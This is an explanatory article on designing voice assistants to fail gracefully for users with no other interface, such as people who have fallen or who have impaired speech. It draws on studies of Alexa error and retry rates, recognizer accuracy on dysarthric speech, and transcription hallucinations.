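# Designing assistants that degrade gracefully when users have no alternative interface

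## Users with no alternative interface and the choices an assistant has

A voice assistant is a program that carries out spoken requests to place calls, set reminders, switch lights on or off and answer questions. The best known, Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant, run on phones and smart speakers. Most owners can also do these things without the assistant, by picking up the phone, tapping a screen or walking to the light switch. A user has no alternative interface when the assistant's normal channel, usually speech, is the only one they can use at that moment.

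Suppose a woman falls in her bathroom and cannot get up, and her phone is in the kitchen. She asks the smart speaker in the hall to call her daughter, and it replies, "Sorry, I didn't get that." Someone with a phone within reach could dial instead. She can't, so how long she stays on the floor may depend on what the speaker does next.

Falls like hers are common in old age. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, 53 of those could not get up without help at least once, and 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more, which researchers call a "long lie". *Comparing the impact of active floor-rise training with video demonstration* links long lies to slower recovery, more hospital admissions and higher mortality. According to *Concept of the term long lie*,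 78% of people over 65 who fall need help to get up, and almost half of falls happen when nobody else is there.

People who have an alarm button do not always use it after a fall. Fleming and Brayne recorded 143 falls in which the person was alone and could not get up. In 141 of them the person had some kind of call alarm, but in 113 of those they did not use it. Some did not want to. One had taken the pendant off for bed, left it out of reach on the bedside table, and lay on the floor all night. A speaker that responds to a voice from across the room could help in such cases, provided it works.

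### Who ends up with one channel

Some people permanently, or almost permanently, lack an alternative interface. Eric, a quadriplegic man whose account Amazon published, was in bed when he heard his caregiver coughing in another room and got no answer when he called out. He happened to be on his laptop and could have used it to reach his mother. Afterwards he asked his family how he would call for help in an emergency, and he found Alexa while looking for an answer.

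Blind people can often use a phone with a screen reader, software that reads the display aloud, but not every app works with one. Dementia can prevent people from using a telephone even when they are physically able to operate it. Pradhan (2018), in *Exploring the Accessibility of Home-Based, Voice-Controlled Intelligent Personal Assistants*, cites a review about a user with dementia who sometimes forgets how to dial but can call his partner by voice. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) examines long-term home use by an adult with Down syndrome, for whom speech can reduce the difficulty of reading, writing and using complicated menus. Some people own no smartphone. Rajan, Furgal and colleagues, in *Exploring the Utility of Digital Voice Assistants for Primary Care Patients*, cite a 2024 survey in which 79% of Americans over 65 had one.

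People with impaired speech are in the most awkward position, because a smart speaker requires them to use speech, the form of input they find hardest. Some have no better option, for instance when a disease has weakened both their hands and their voice.

Other people lose their alternatives temporarily. Amazon's *Alexa was there when this grandmother needed help* describes how Rebecca, who calls herself tech savvy, fell in her bathroom and tried to call her children from her smartwatch. The watch could not connect because her phone was at the other end of the house. Blind Veterans UK's *Last night Alexa saved my life* recounts how a storage bed collapsed on the arm of Carole Brown, an 80-year-old with sight loss who lives alone. She could not reach her mobile phone and her home alarm had no signal, so she phoned her doctor through Alexa, which she had learned to use only days before. The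 doctor called the emergency services, and help came within the hour.

A person with a permanent disability can tell the assistant about it in advance, practise, and arrange a second way to call for help. A man with the muscle-wasting disease ALS, writing as tomd (2021) in *Anyone use Alexa to make phone calls*, keeps a phone on the floor as a backup, and it worked when he fell. Someone who gets trapped under a bed has had no chance to warn the assistant. Because an assistant cannot tell from a user profile who has suddenly lost their other ways to call for help, it has to treat any call for help as one that may come from someone with no alternative.

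Rajan and colleagues' best figures on how much disabled people rely on assistants come from a survey of 218 patients at three Michigan clinics between 2019 and 2021. Among those who had used an assistant, 63.8% of people with visual disabilities relied on it at least sometimes for everyday needs, compared with 32.7% of people without. But people with visual disabilities were also more likely never to have tried one (39.0% against 24.6%), and the difference in reliance between people with and without physical disabilities was too small to distinguish from chance. Heavy reliance therefore seems to be concentrated among a subset of disabled people.

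Pradhan's evidence is broader but weaker. From more than 61,000 Amazon reviews of Echo devices, she selected 346 that described use by a person with a disability. Of these, 37.9% mentioned a visual impairment, 30.6% a motor impairment, 13.6% a speech impairment and 11.8% a cognitive impairment. Nineteen concerned a short-term condition, such as recovery from surgery. The reviews were overwhelmingly positive, though people who could not get the device to work may never have written one. In *All in the Same Boat*, Storer, Judge and Branham interviewed six couples in which one partner used a screen reader. In five of the six, that partner had been the first to want an assistant. Storer and her colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that blind people may tolerate imperfect assistants because they have no other way to use certain apps, which is the closest evidence to the situation discussed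 here. The survey figures measure reliance, and a person can rely on a speaker every day while also having a phone they can use.

### From wake word to spoken reply

The request "Alexa, call my daughter" has to pass through seven stages, and users have had trouble at every one.

1. Wake word. A small program on the speaker listens continuously for one word and ignores everything else. It can react to the wrong sound, as Rajan and colleagues point out, and it does nothing for a user who forgets the word. One of Pradhan's reviews described an 89-year-old with that difficulty.
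2. Recording. The speaker captures what follows until it detects a pause. Reviewers complained that the device timed out before the person had finished talking.
3. Network. The speaker sends the recording over the home Wi-Fi and the internet to the company's servers, which do most of the work.
4. Transcription. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), seven participants spoke to an assistant at home; one was understood all the time and two less than half the time.
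5. Interpretation. Software works out which action the text asks for and with what details: a phone call, to this daughter, at this number.
6. Action. The servers carry out the request, often through a separate service. On 23 July 2026 Alexa stopped connecting with Ring, Amazon's home security brand, as Younker (2026), in *Amazon Alexa was down*, reported.
7. Spoken reply. The servers turn the answer into speech and the speaker plays it. Three of Pradhan's reviews came from homes where a user with hearing loss struggled to make out the voice.

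Newer assistants use a large language model for interpretation, which copes better with loose phrasing. The microphone, the Wi-Fi and the phone connection remain.

"Sorry, I didn't get that" is a rather informative error message. It normally means that the smart speaker has power, the wake word worked, and the problem is in the transcription or interpretation. The woman on the floor can usefully try again, louder or in other words. She would learn much less from silence, which could mean that the speaker is unplugged or muted, or that she is too far away.

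A fluent reply can hide from users that the assistant has misunderstood them. LouAnn Dagen, a 66-year-old stroke survivor in a Michigan nursing home, died of coronavirus in 2020. CNN (2020) reported that her sister later found about 40 recordings of her talking to Alexa, and in some she asked how to stop her pain. BuzzFeed News' *Oh, Alexa, I’m Going To Hurt* describes one in which she asked, "How do I get to the police", and the device gave her directions to the nearest station. It had evidently transcribed her words well enough, and the reply fit them literally, but a sick woman in a nursing home was unlikely to want a route. Nothing in the reply would have shown her that the device had misunderstood. Dagen did have other channels, including staff and video calls to her sister, and nobody can say that a better reply would have changed the outcome.

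### Confirm, retry, escalate, alert

An assistant that runs into trouble with a request can respond in four ways, separately or together.

Before acting, an assistant can check that it has understood the user by asking a question such as "Do you want to call Anna?" Kim, Ugboya and Ogunmwonyi (2025), in *User Study*, proposed such a step after 41 people with visual disabilities and 38 sighted people had used an Echo for a week. The speaker would repeat the command and wait for the user to verify it. This helps prevent calls to the wrong person, but it adds another exchange, and the "yes" could also be misheard because it goes through the same microphone and speech recognition as the request.

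An assistant can retry a failed task by itself, for instance by redialling a call that did not connect, and the user may never notice. Or it can ask the user to repeat or rephrase the request, which shifts the work to the person on the floor. One of Kim and colleagues' participants complained, "I had to keep repeating myself," and older adults have the same problem at home.

An assistant can escalate by passing the task to a human helper, who takes over with the user. Amazon's *Call Urgent Response with Alexa Emergency Assist* describes a service in which the user says "Call for help" and the call goes to an agent who can request police, fire or ambulance. Amazon states that this is not a 911 service and that Alexa does not call 911 by default, which telephone law helps explain.

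An assistant can alert someone outside the conversation that the user may need help. The same Amazon service also does this by notifying the user's emergency contacts whenever a call goes to an agent. An alert doesn't have to involve a phone. In one family in Pradhan's reviews, a son with ALS could make the lights blink in another room. Alerts can fail through false alarms, which go out when nobody needs help, or missed alarms, where someone needs help but no alert goes out.

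Escalating and alerting both bring in another person, and products tend to bundle them, but only escalating puts the user in conversation with someone. After an escalation, that person can ask the woman where she is and whether she is bleeding. An alert only sends a message to her daughter's phone, and the daughter may be asleep.

### Uncertainty and failure

The appropriate response depends on what has gone wrong. In cases of uncertainty, the parts work but the assistant may have misunderstood, as when speech recognition software rates "Anna" and "Hannah" as almost equally likely. The user can resolve this by giving more information, so it makes sense to confirm the request or ask the user to rephrase it. Failure means that a part does not work. During an outage like the one in July 2026, a homeowner could repeat a request to the security system ten times, perfectly pronounced, without success.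 The system needs to retry on its own, switch to a fallback (a second route or method that takes over when the first fails) or tell the user plainly that the function is down.

Users cannot easily tell a network fault from a failure to recognize their speech, especially if the assistant gives the same apology for both. A smart speaker that responds to a network fault with "please say that again" asks someone in pain to repeat herself when repeating won't help. She may conclude that her voice is the problem.

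*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a defective router. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a request stuck in a queue. A failure occurs when the service the user receives deviates from correct service, such as when a call does not go through. Many errors never become failures, and an automatic retry is one way to stop them. By this definition, the directions to the police station were also a failure, at least judged by what Dagen seems to have wanted, even though every component was running. An assistant can fail when it does not notice its own uncertainty.

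### Degrading, stopping and failing silently

Avižienis and colleagues describe a system as being in a "degraded mode" after a partial failure, in which some functions fail and others survive. Their examples include slow, limited and emergency service. Graceful degradation means planning for such failures so that the system loses functions in a chosen order, the most important ones survive, and the user knows what still works. A speaker that has lost its internet connection might stop providing music and weather but still be able to place one call over a mobile network, and announce this change to the user.

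Another approach is to stop safely. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if it fails, to an acceptable extent, only by halting, and fail-safe if its failures are all minor ones. Halting is usually safe for a machine that could crush someone's hand, but for a speaker it is safe only if the user has something else to turn to. An assistant that halts in the middle of a song causes a minor failure, but halting during the woman's request could be catastrophic in their sense, meaning that the harm is far out of proportion to the benefit of normal service.

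A silent failure gives the user no sign that anything is wrong. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled failure" and use "silent failure" only for a system that delivers no service at all.) It takes away the woman's one advantage, her ability to try something else. In Fleming and Brayne's study, a carer found a confused participant on the floor who wrongly thought she had set off her alarm. The alarm may have been working perfectly, but she kept waiting for help that nobody had sent.

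Whether a failure is silent also depends on the user's senses, since a blind person can't see a warning light. One of Pradhan's interviewees, who had little vision, could not see the orange light that the Echo shows during setup. Later versions added sound.

### Why "open the app to continue" is a dead end

Voice assistants have long sent users to a phone app for anything complicated. Pradhan found that the Echo needed its app for setup and sometimes referred users to it for detailed explanations or troubleshooting. Half of the 16 visually impaired owners she interviewed had problems with the app, although 15 of the 16 owned a smartphone. Blind Veterans UK, which recommends Alexa, tells its members they will still need a screen to register an account and enter details such as telephone numbers.

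Falling back to the app therefore requires the sight, working hands, or nearby phone that the user lacks. Reviewed's *7 ways Alexa and Google Assistant can help keep people with disabilities* explains that Google offered emergency calling to subscribers inside the Google Home app on their phones. The feature is useless when the phone is out of reach, and a user who can reach it can just dial 911.

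Setup on a screen is less of an obstacle if a relative or a trainer can do it in advance, but it sometimes has to be repeated. Ten of Pradhan's 16 interviewees found setup difficult, either at the start or whenever the device lost its internet connection. A brief router fault can therefore leave a blind person who lives alone without a working speaker until someone comes to reconnect it.

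## Repeating a failed request to Alexa in older adults' homes

Even with power and internet access, a smart speaker can fail to do what its user asks, and most people then ask again. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, measured how often asking again works. They put Amazon Echo Dot speakers in 15 homes for four weeks and recorded what people said to Alexa, what it did, and what they tried next.

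The 19 participants were aged 66 to 94, and 11 of them lived alone. Two used wheelchairs, one wore a hearing aid and one had vision problems. None reported memory problems. A researcher set up each speaker, switched on a setting that gives slow talkers more time, demonstrated the main functions and left printed instructions.

Mahmood and colleagues built a recorder with a light sensor because Amazon's logs omit some failed requests and label others only "Unknown". It started when the blue ring on the speaker lit up and ran until ten seconds after the ring went dark, long enough to record a second attempt or a muttered complaint. They collected 2,552 exchanges, each a request and Alexa's response or lack of one, and found errors in 632 of them (24.8%). The weekly error rate stayed between 20% and 30% throughout, and participants got no better at fixing errors.

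The one-in-four figure may be too low for someone calling from another room, because when the device doesn't detect its wake word, the ring stays dark and the recorder normally doesn't start.

### What went wrong

For each kind of error, the last column below gives the share that the next attempt fixed. The total includes errors after which the person did not try again.

| What happened | Errors | Fixed on next attempt |
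|---|---|---|
| Alexa transcribed the words correctly but did the wrong thing | 204 | 27.0% |
| Alexa transcribed the words correctly but said it didn't know | 130 | 10.8% |
| Alexa did not pick up the request | 69 | 36.2% |
| Alexa transcribed the words correctly but did not respond | 57 | 17.5% |
| The user said "Alexis" instead of "Alexa" | 49 | 30.6% |
| Alexa transcribed the words wrongly | 40 | 35.0% |
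| Alexa picked up only part of the request | 29 | 27.6% |
| The user did not finish the request | 23 | 56.5% |
| Alexa reported trouble and asked the user to try again | 15 | 26.7% |
| Alexa woke when nobody had called it | 15 | 6.7% |
| Alexa interrupted the user | 1 | 100% |

In 406 of the 632 errors, Alexa recognized the words correctly but failed at a later step, mostly interpretation, so speaking more clearly could not have helped. The next attempt fixed only 20% of these errors, compared with 32% of the 154 speech recognition errors.

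Another 175 errors, with some overlap, normally ended in silence, which left anyone who could not see the ring without feedback. These errors were requests that Alexa did not pick up, requests that it transcribed without responding, and calls to "Alexis".

Calls and messages were much more reliable. Mahmood and colleagues classed 71 exchanges as communication, and all but one succeeded. This is encouraging for someone who depends on a speaker to reach family, but 71 exchanges are too few to rule out a 5% failure rate. These were also presumably ordinary calls by people who were not in pain.

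Reminders were surprisingly bad. Of 251 exchanges about reminders, 88 failed, and in 69 of those the person was trying to stop a reminder that was already ringing. People said "Thank you" or "I got it", as they would to a person, while Alexa was waiting for something like "Stop". (A table in the same paper gives reminders a success rate of 48.6%, which would mean about 129 failures, so 88 may be an undercount.)

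One 73-year-old woman used Alexa to remind her to take her medicine. When the reminder rang, she told Alexa that she had taken it, and Alexa replied that it didn't know that. She said so again, with the same result. When she said "Cancel medicine", Alexa asked about the date of an event. The ringing stopped only when she said "Cancel the alert". She had been clear from the start, but she had to guess the phrase that would work.

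### What people did next

The total of 632 counts every failed exchange, so a person whose request failed four times added four to it. Mahmood and colleagues also grouped successive failures of the same request, which left 346 distinct errors. In 108 of these, the person did not retry. The results for the 238 in which they did are below, with percentages given as shares of the retries in each row.

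| | Retries | Worked | Person gave up | Person tried again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First retry | 238 | 107 (45%) | 43 (18%) | 88 (37%) |
| Second retry | 88 | 26 (30%) | 18 (20%) | 44 (50%) |
| Third retry | 44 | 15 (34%) | 29 gave up or tried again | |

The paper gives 15.19% for the 43 people who gave up after one retry. That is 43 divided by 283, which is probably a typo for 238. Participants eventually solved 160 problems, which the paper reports as both 46% of the 346 distinct errors and 25% of the 632 failed exchanges.

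Retries failed about four times as often as new requests. The counts imply 446 retries, of which 286 (64%) failed, compared with 346 (16%) of the remaining 2,106 exchanges.

People most often responded to an error by repeating the request (373 cases), but this category seems to include rewording, so the study can't show whether rewording works better than repeating the same words. Alexa tried to repair only 29 of the 632 errors, typically by asking for a missing detail, and those repairs succeeded notably more often than the ones people started. Some of that difference must be because these errors were easier to repair, since Alexa had already identified what was missing.

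In about 80% of breakdowns, people showed they had noticed a problem by reacting aloud or trying to fix it. In the rest, they may have noticed but not cared. Dropping a question about a baseball game does no harm, and most requests in this study were similarly minor. Someone who needs help will probably keep trying for longer, but second and third retries succeeded less often than first ones.

### Why retries fail together

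If 25% of requests failed and each attempt were independent of the ones before, three attempts in a row would fail with probability 0.25³, or about 1.6%. Asking users to repeat themselves would then be a fine policy, because almost everyone would succeed by the third try.

Now suppose that requests come in two kinds. Easy ones make up 80% and fail 10% of the time. Hard ones make up 20% and fail 85% of the time, perhaps because the software has no match for the wording, or because the speaker is behind a closed door. The failure rate on the first try is the same as before:

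0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.25

But the chance of three failures in a row is now

0.8 × 0.10³ + 0.2 × 0.85³ ≈ 0.124

or about 12%, nearly eight times as high. An average failure rate therefore says very little about someone who has only one way to ask. Two speakers could both fail on a quarter of requests, and one would leave 1.6% of users stuck after three tries while the other left 12%.

Each failure is also evidence that the request is hard. In the example, the chance that a request is hard rises from 20% before the first attempt to 68% after one failure and 95% after two. A third identical attempt would then fail 81% of the time.

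The real data look much more like the second case. If each attempt had failed independently at the 16% rate of new requests, about nine requests would have failed three times in a row. In the study, 62 did, even though people had already dropped 151 others after one or two failures. Differences between people could explain part of this, since Alexa will keep transcribing some voices badly, as could differences between requests.

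An error in one utterance also makes an error in the next more likely, as Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) found in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* and others had found before them. Bohus and Rudnicky suggest that people lose patience and that their speech drifts further from the speech the recognizer is designed for. When the woman on the bathroom floor raises her voice at a speaker in the hall, her speech may become harder to recognize with each try.

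### Changing something between attempts

A retry should therefore change the wording, the question, the microphone or the recognizer. *Google Home made users say the weirdest thing to set an alarm* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that for several days in August 2026, some Google speakers and displays did not respond to requests such as "set an alarm for 8:30 AM". Repeating the request did not help. Some owners succeeded by asking for an alarm first and giving the time only when the speaker asked for it, and others by choosing an exact hour. The fault affected both the old Google Assistant and its successor, so it was probably on Google's side. The silence gave users no hint of either workaround. They found them by experimenting and swapping tips on Reddit, which is not an option for somebody whose only interface is the speaker.

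Long before smart speakers existed, Bohus and Rudnicky compared ways to recover from failed requests. They had 46 people, mostly students and staff at Carnegie Mellon University, book conference rooms by talking to a computer over the phone. They studied non-understandings, where the system gets no usable interpretation, as opposed to misunderstandings, where it gets a wrong one. For half of the participants, the system chose at random among ten prompts after each non-understanding. A prompt counted as successful if the system correctly understood the next thing the person said.

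Asking people to repeat themselves worked 33.7% of the time, hardly better than saying nothing (31.2%). Asking them to rephrase worked 48.6% of the time, and giving a long help message with sample answers worked 58.5% of the time. Moving on to a different question worked best, at 64.4%. For example, a system that had failed to learn whether the caller wanted a small or a large room would suggest a particular room. The differences among the top few prompts could have been due to chance, but their advantage over asking people to repeat themselves was statistically significant.

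For the other participants, a researcher listened in and chose each prompt within a second or two, and asking for a repeat then worked 53.0% of the time. Repeating helps when a slamming door has drowned out the request, but not when a caller says "erase reservation" to a system that accepts only "cancel" and "delete". Having a researcher choose the prompts also raised the share of tasks that non-native speakers completed from 31.6% to 57.4%, while native speakers stayed at 85.2%. There were only 12 non-native speakers, and no system of the time could have matched the researcher, who could hear what the computer could not. Still, the people whose speech the system recognized worst gained the most from well-chosen prompts, and the same is probably true of people with frail or frightened voices.

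The reasoning applies to Alexa better than the exact percentages do, because speech recognition has improved enormously since 2005 and the percentages were measured over a phone line with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. If a smart speaker has failed to recognize whom the woman wants to call, it could ask "Do you need help?", which she can answer in one word. The question still has to lead to the right goal, and acting on a wrong guess causes separate problems that confirmation has to address.

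The system should also offer this kind of help without being asked. Bohus and Rudnicky told participants they could say "Help" at any time, but people did so in only 7 of 226 sessions.

Designers can also change the recognizer. The room-booking system ran two recognizers on the same audio and used the result with the higher confidence score. This helps only when the two make different mistakes, and recognizers trained on similar voices may well fail on the same person. A second microphone nearer the user addresses errors caused by distance and noise instead.

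An assistant can also keep the part of a request that it did understand. Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez (2023), in *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants*, gave Siri and Google Assistant requests that ended in deliberate gibberish. When asked to call someone whose name was garbled, Siri replied, "Who would you like to call?" This is a good way to retry because the user has less to say the second time. When asked for directions to a garbled street name, Google Assistant gave the route to the user's home. A guess like that could help a person who is lost, but it could go wrong with a phone call.

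Sending the user to a screen also changes the interaction, but it doesn't help someone with no alternative interface. Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez describe a 2021 study in which Motta and Quaresma counted an assistant's requests for manual interaction as errors, alongside mishearing and wrong actions. The study recorded nine such requests, for example to save or cancel an event by hand. Motta and Quaresma counted them as errors only because users find them a nuisance.

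By the time of Bohus and Rudnicky's experiment, a phone system might apologize and repeat its question after the first failure, give more help after the second, and transfer the caller to a human operator after the third. This sequence is reasonable for a room booking but slow for a possible call for help, because after two failures the odds in the example above already favour doing something else. Transferring a call from a home speaker also requires someone to receive it.

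### Assistants that run on language models

Mahmood and colleagues studied the old Alexa, which had to match each request to a command it knew. Large language models should help most with the most common errors in the study, in which Alexa heard the words correctly but misunderstood the request. In the last two weeks, participants could use ChatGPT through Alexa. Only four households tried it, and 20 of the 64 exchanges failed (31%), compared with 43% of ordinary information questions to Alexa. Most of the failures came from Alexa rather than ChatGPT, because Alexa cut people off, misheard them, or did not recognize that they wanted to stop.

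Amazon began offering Alexa+, its version of Alexa built on language models, in March 2025 and released it fully in the United States in February 2026, according to BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026*. It handles natural speech much better. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* describes how the old Alexa regularly failed to understand the reviewer's five-year-old son because of his "ums", pauses and repeated words, whereas Alexa+ understood him almost every time. Alexa+ also worked out which lamp was "the light over the sink", and turned on the exhaust fan when told that the bathroom was damp. An older person who pauses mid-sentence or forgets what a device is called could reasonably expect similar gains.

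Simple commands became less reliable with Alexa+, however. *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (The Star, 2025) reports that Alexa+ did not respond when the reviewer asked it to cancel an alarm, a request he had made to the old Alexa hundreds of times. A review that Siegler quotes on his website describes basic features that now fail or "require new phrasing every time", and waits of up to 15 seconds for some requests. Alexa+ also said it had to create a routine before it could run the bathroom fan for 15 minutes, which the old Alexa did on request. 9to5Mac attributes the trouble to the difficulty of combining fixed rules with a language model, and reports that Amazon executives conceded there were still "edges to sand".

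Inconsistent responses matter more to some users than to others. A person who has learned one phrase for calling her daughter loses a dependable way to reach her if that phrase starts working only most of the time, even if the assistant now understands a hundred other phrases. Software that responds inconsistently to the same words may succeed when she repeats a request, where the old Alexa would have failed again, but that is too unreliable for an emergency.

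Complaints continued through 2026. mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) describes how a German commentator who had used Alexa for years switched off the new version, Alexa+, after a week. He had found the old Alexa limited but useful for lights, timers and alarms, and thought Amazon had spoiled the features that worked.

Gemini for Home, Google's replacement for Google Assistant, has followed a similar course. Early users complained that it cut them off while they were speaking, and Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements* reports a fix. *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in September 2026 voice control failed for some lights with non-English names. Most households had easy requests and would have noticed nothing, while an affected household had a hard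 one and could have repeated its lamp's name many times without success. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that by November common commands had become faster, Google had fixed bugs in follow-up requests and in stopping music, and some users were starting to like the assistant more.

All of this evidence comes from reviewers, users' complaints and companies' own announcements, and there is no count of failures to compare with the 632. We can be fairly confident that the new assistants understand loose and hesitant speech better, and less confident that their reliability on simple commands fell at first and has partly recovered.

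Fluent assistants also produce errors that no retry policy can catch. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the columnist David Pogue, writing as pogueman, describes asking Alexa+ how to see a history of his commands and being directed to buttons in the phone app that did not exist. During a test by Fortune (2025), Alexa+ announced that Spotify was playing when the reviewer could hear nothing. A user can easily notice missing music but may not notice that a message never reached her daughter.

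## Confirming commands from people with impaired speech

A spoken confirmation works only if the assistant understands the answer. People whose speech is hard to recognize need to be asked for confirmation most often, but the assistant is also most likely to misrecognize their "yes."

Speech can be impaired in different ways. Dysarthria is weakness or poor coordination of the muscles used for speaking, common in cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and ALS. Aphasia is a disorder of language itself, usually caused by a stroke, which makes it hard to find words or build sentences. Someone who stammers knows what to say but repeats sounds, stretches them or gets stuck.

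### Word error rate

Researchers usually grade a recognizer by its word error rate. They compare the transcript with what the person said, count the words that the recognizer substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate counts inserted words as errors, so it can exceed 100%. Character error rate is the same calculation on letters, and it is usually lower because a wrong word often has mostly the right letters.

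Neither measure accounts for meaning. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, give the example of a person who said "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise" (20% word error rate) and another wrote "how to spell exercise" (40%). The second made more errors but preserved the question. An assistant that drops the first word of "don't unlock the door" has a 25% error rate and does the opposite of what the user wanted.

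### Recognition in 2025 and 2026

The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois has the largest collection of impaired speech, with recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke. In the project's first public challenge, Zheng and colleagues tested systems from 22 teams on speakers who weren't in their training data. The winner had a word error rate of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for an unmodified version of Whisper, OpenAI's free recognizer. About three quarters of the test speech came from people with Parkinson's, the group whose speech is easiest to recognize.

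The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) says its second challenge adds more varied speech and live transcription. Only 13 of the 193 people in its hidden tests have Parkinson's. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* that their best entry got 11.69% of words wrong on the first hidden test, versus 21.53% for the official baseline. Their later live entries ran on ordinary processors and typically produced the final text about half a second after the person stopped speaking. A recognizer like that could plausibly run in the home and keep working without the internet.

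Results differ widely between conditions, which the averages don't show. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on the project's recordings. They then trained one, Voxtral-Small, on impaired speech and tested it on speakers who were not in the training data.

| Condition | Speakers | Word error rate before training | After training |
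|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 249 | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| ALS | 70 | 18.3% | 5.9% |
| Down syndrome | 21 | 25.7% | 15.2% |
| Cerebral palsy | 97 | 34.7% | 18.0% |

Severity affects recognition accuracy at least as much as diagnosis does. In tests by Moure and colleagues, the best model without extra training got 4.4% of words wrong in recordings that clinicians had rated in the normal range, 35.7% at severity level 3, 47.7% at level 4 and 73.6% at level 5, though only ten recordings were at level 5. Nguyen and colleagues grouped their speakers by how accurately Whisper recognized them. For the 26 it recognized worst, training cut the character error rate on new sentences from 51.9% to 30.6%, which is still high but was the largest proportional reduction in any group.

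With aphasia, even a perfect transcript may not contain the request, because the person could not produce a word it needed. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Kollapally and Akers in which the best of four recognizers had a median word error rate of about 21%, and all four under-represented verbs. This is a problem for spoken commands, since "Anna" without a verb could mean call her, message her or play her voicemail.

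Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, tested 11 speech recognition models on interviews with people who stammer. The best model had an error rate of 13.85% when scored against the words the speakers intended, with repetitions removed. It removed many repetitions by using the surrounding words to infer unclear sounds, but this also led it to produce plausible words that nobody had said. "To Callier Center" became "to Calgary center", and "I had therapy", said with several repeated sounds, became "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat."

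Researchers can download all these models. Smart speakers use their makers' own recognizers, which could be better or worse on impaired speech, although staff from Amazon, Apple and Google co-wrote the first challenge's paper.

### Adapting a recognizer to one person

Strangers rarely understand Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, but his family and close colleagues do, which suggested to him that a machine could learn his speech too. He recorded 765 samples of his speech, totaling 3 hours and 22 minutes, with a webcam microphone and used them to train Whisper on a desktop computer (Condado and Lobo, 2026, *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*). The word error rate fell from 30.4% to 12.4% on 100 new sentences written by his colleague Fernando Lobo. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) reports word error rates below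 10% for a German speaker with severe dysarthria.

Three hours of reading aloud is a lot to ask of someone who finds speaking hard. *The Universal Personalizer* (2025) describes a model that instead receives a few of the user's transcribed recordings with each new request. Moure and colleagues report a word error rate of about 5% for this approach, though on a different test set from their own.

They also tried the much easier approach of telling ten models the speaker's diagnosis and how clinicians rated the person's speech. This either made little difference to the transcripts or made them worse. In the two models where they checked, a false description was no better than a true one, and unrelated text of the same length harmed the transcripts almost as much. A user who tells an assistant "I have cerebral palsy" should not expect it to understand her better unless its makers have trained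 it on voices like hers.

A home assistant needs to recognize only a few phrases reliably, and the evidence that it can is encouraging. When Nguyen and colleagues tested their model on sentences that the same person had already recorded for training, the character error rate was 0.75%. For the 30 people whose speech the model transcribed least accurately, the rate was 5.84% on such sentences and 29.03% on new ones. They note that this contrast is exaggerated, because they picked those 30 by the model's errors and the recordings came from the same sessions as the training data. Even so, it makes sense to let a user record "call Anna", "help", "stop", "yes" and "no" on a good day.

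A user's speech changes from day to day and with fatigue, which is partly why Condado and Lobo recorded their test sentences on a separate day. Older adults with clear speech were already unlikely to succeed on a second or third attempt with Alexa, and a person with ALS may also have less breath and control with each attempt. Verifying every command, as Kim and colleagues proposed, would roughly double the number of things that person has to say. This would be a useful safeguard for some commands, but it would burden the user needlessly for many others.

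### Words that nobody said

Speech recognizers sometimes output whole phrases that nobody said. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded conversations, through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and 38% of these fabrications were harmful, for example because they described violence. Fabrications were more common for speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia do.

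At a rate of one percent, someone who gives 20 commands a day would encounter invented text about every five days. Most of it would not match any command. Confirmation is a worse problem when the user says nothing, because Whisper can transcribe background noise as words. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, played sounds without speech to Whisper and found that certain invented phrases kept recurring. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the large version produced text for 40.3% of their clips, and that the text was often a repeated acknowledgement. If an assistant asks "Shall I unlock the door?" and then transcribes a running tap as "okay", it would mistake the noise for the user's consent.

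Barański and colleagues reduced the problem by listing commonly invented phrases and deleting them from transcripts. That works for stock subtitle phrases, but an assistant can't put "yes" on the list. It could instead check separately whether anybody spoke. *WhisperD* (2025) reports that Whisper also made the opposite error, writing nothing when a person with dementia spoke too quietly, and that it invented text when it couldn't recognize the words.

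### The cost of asking

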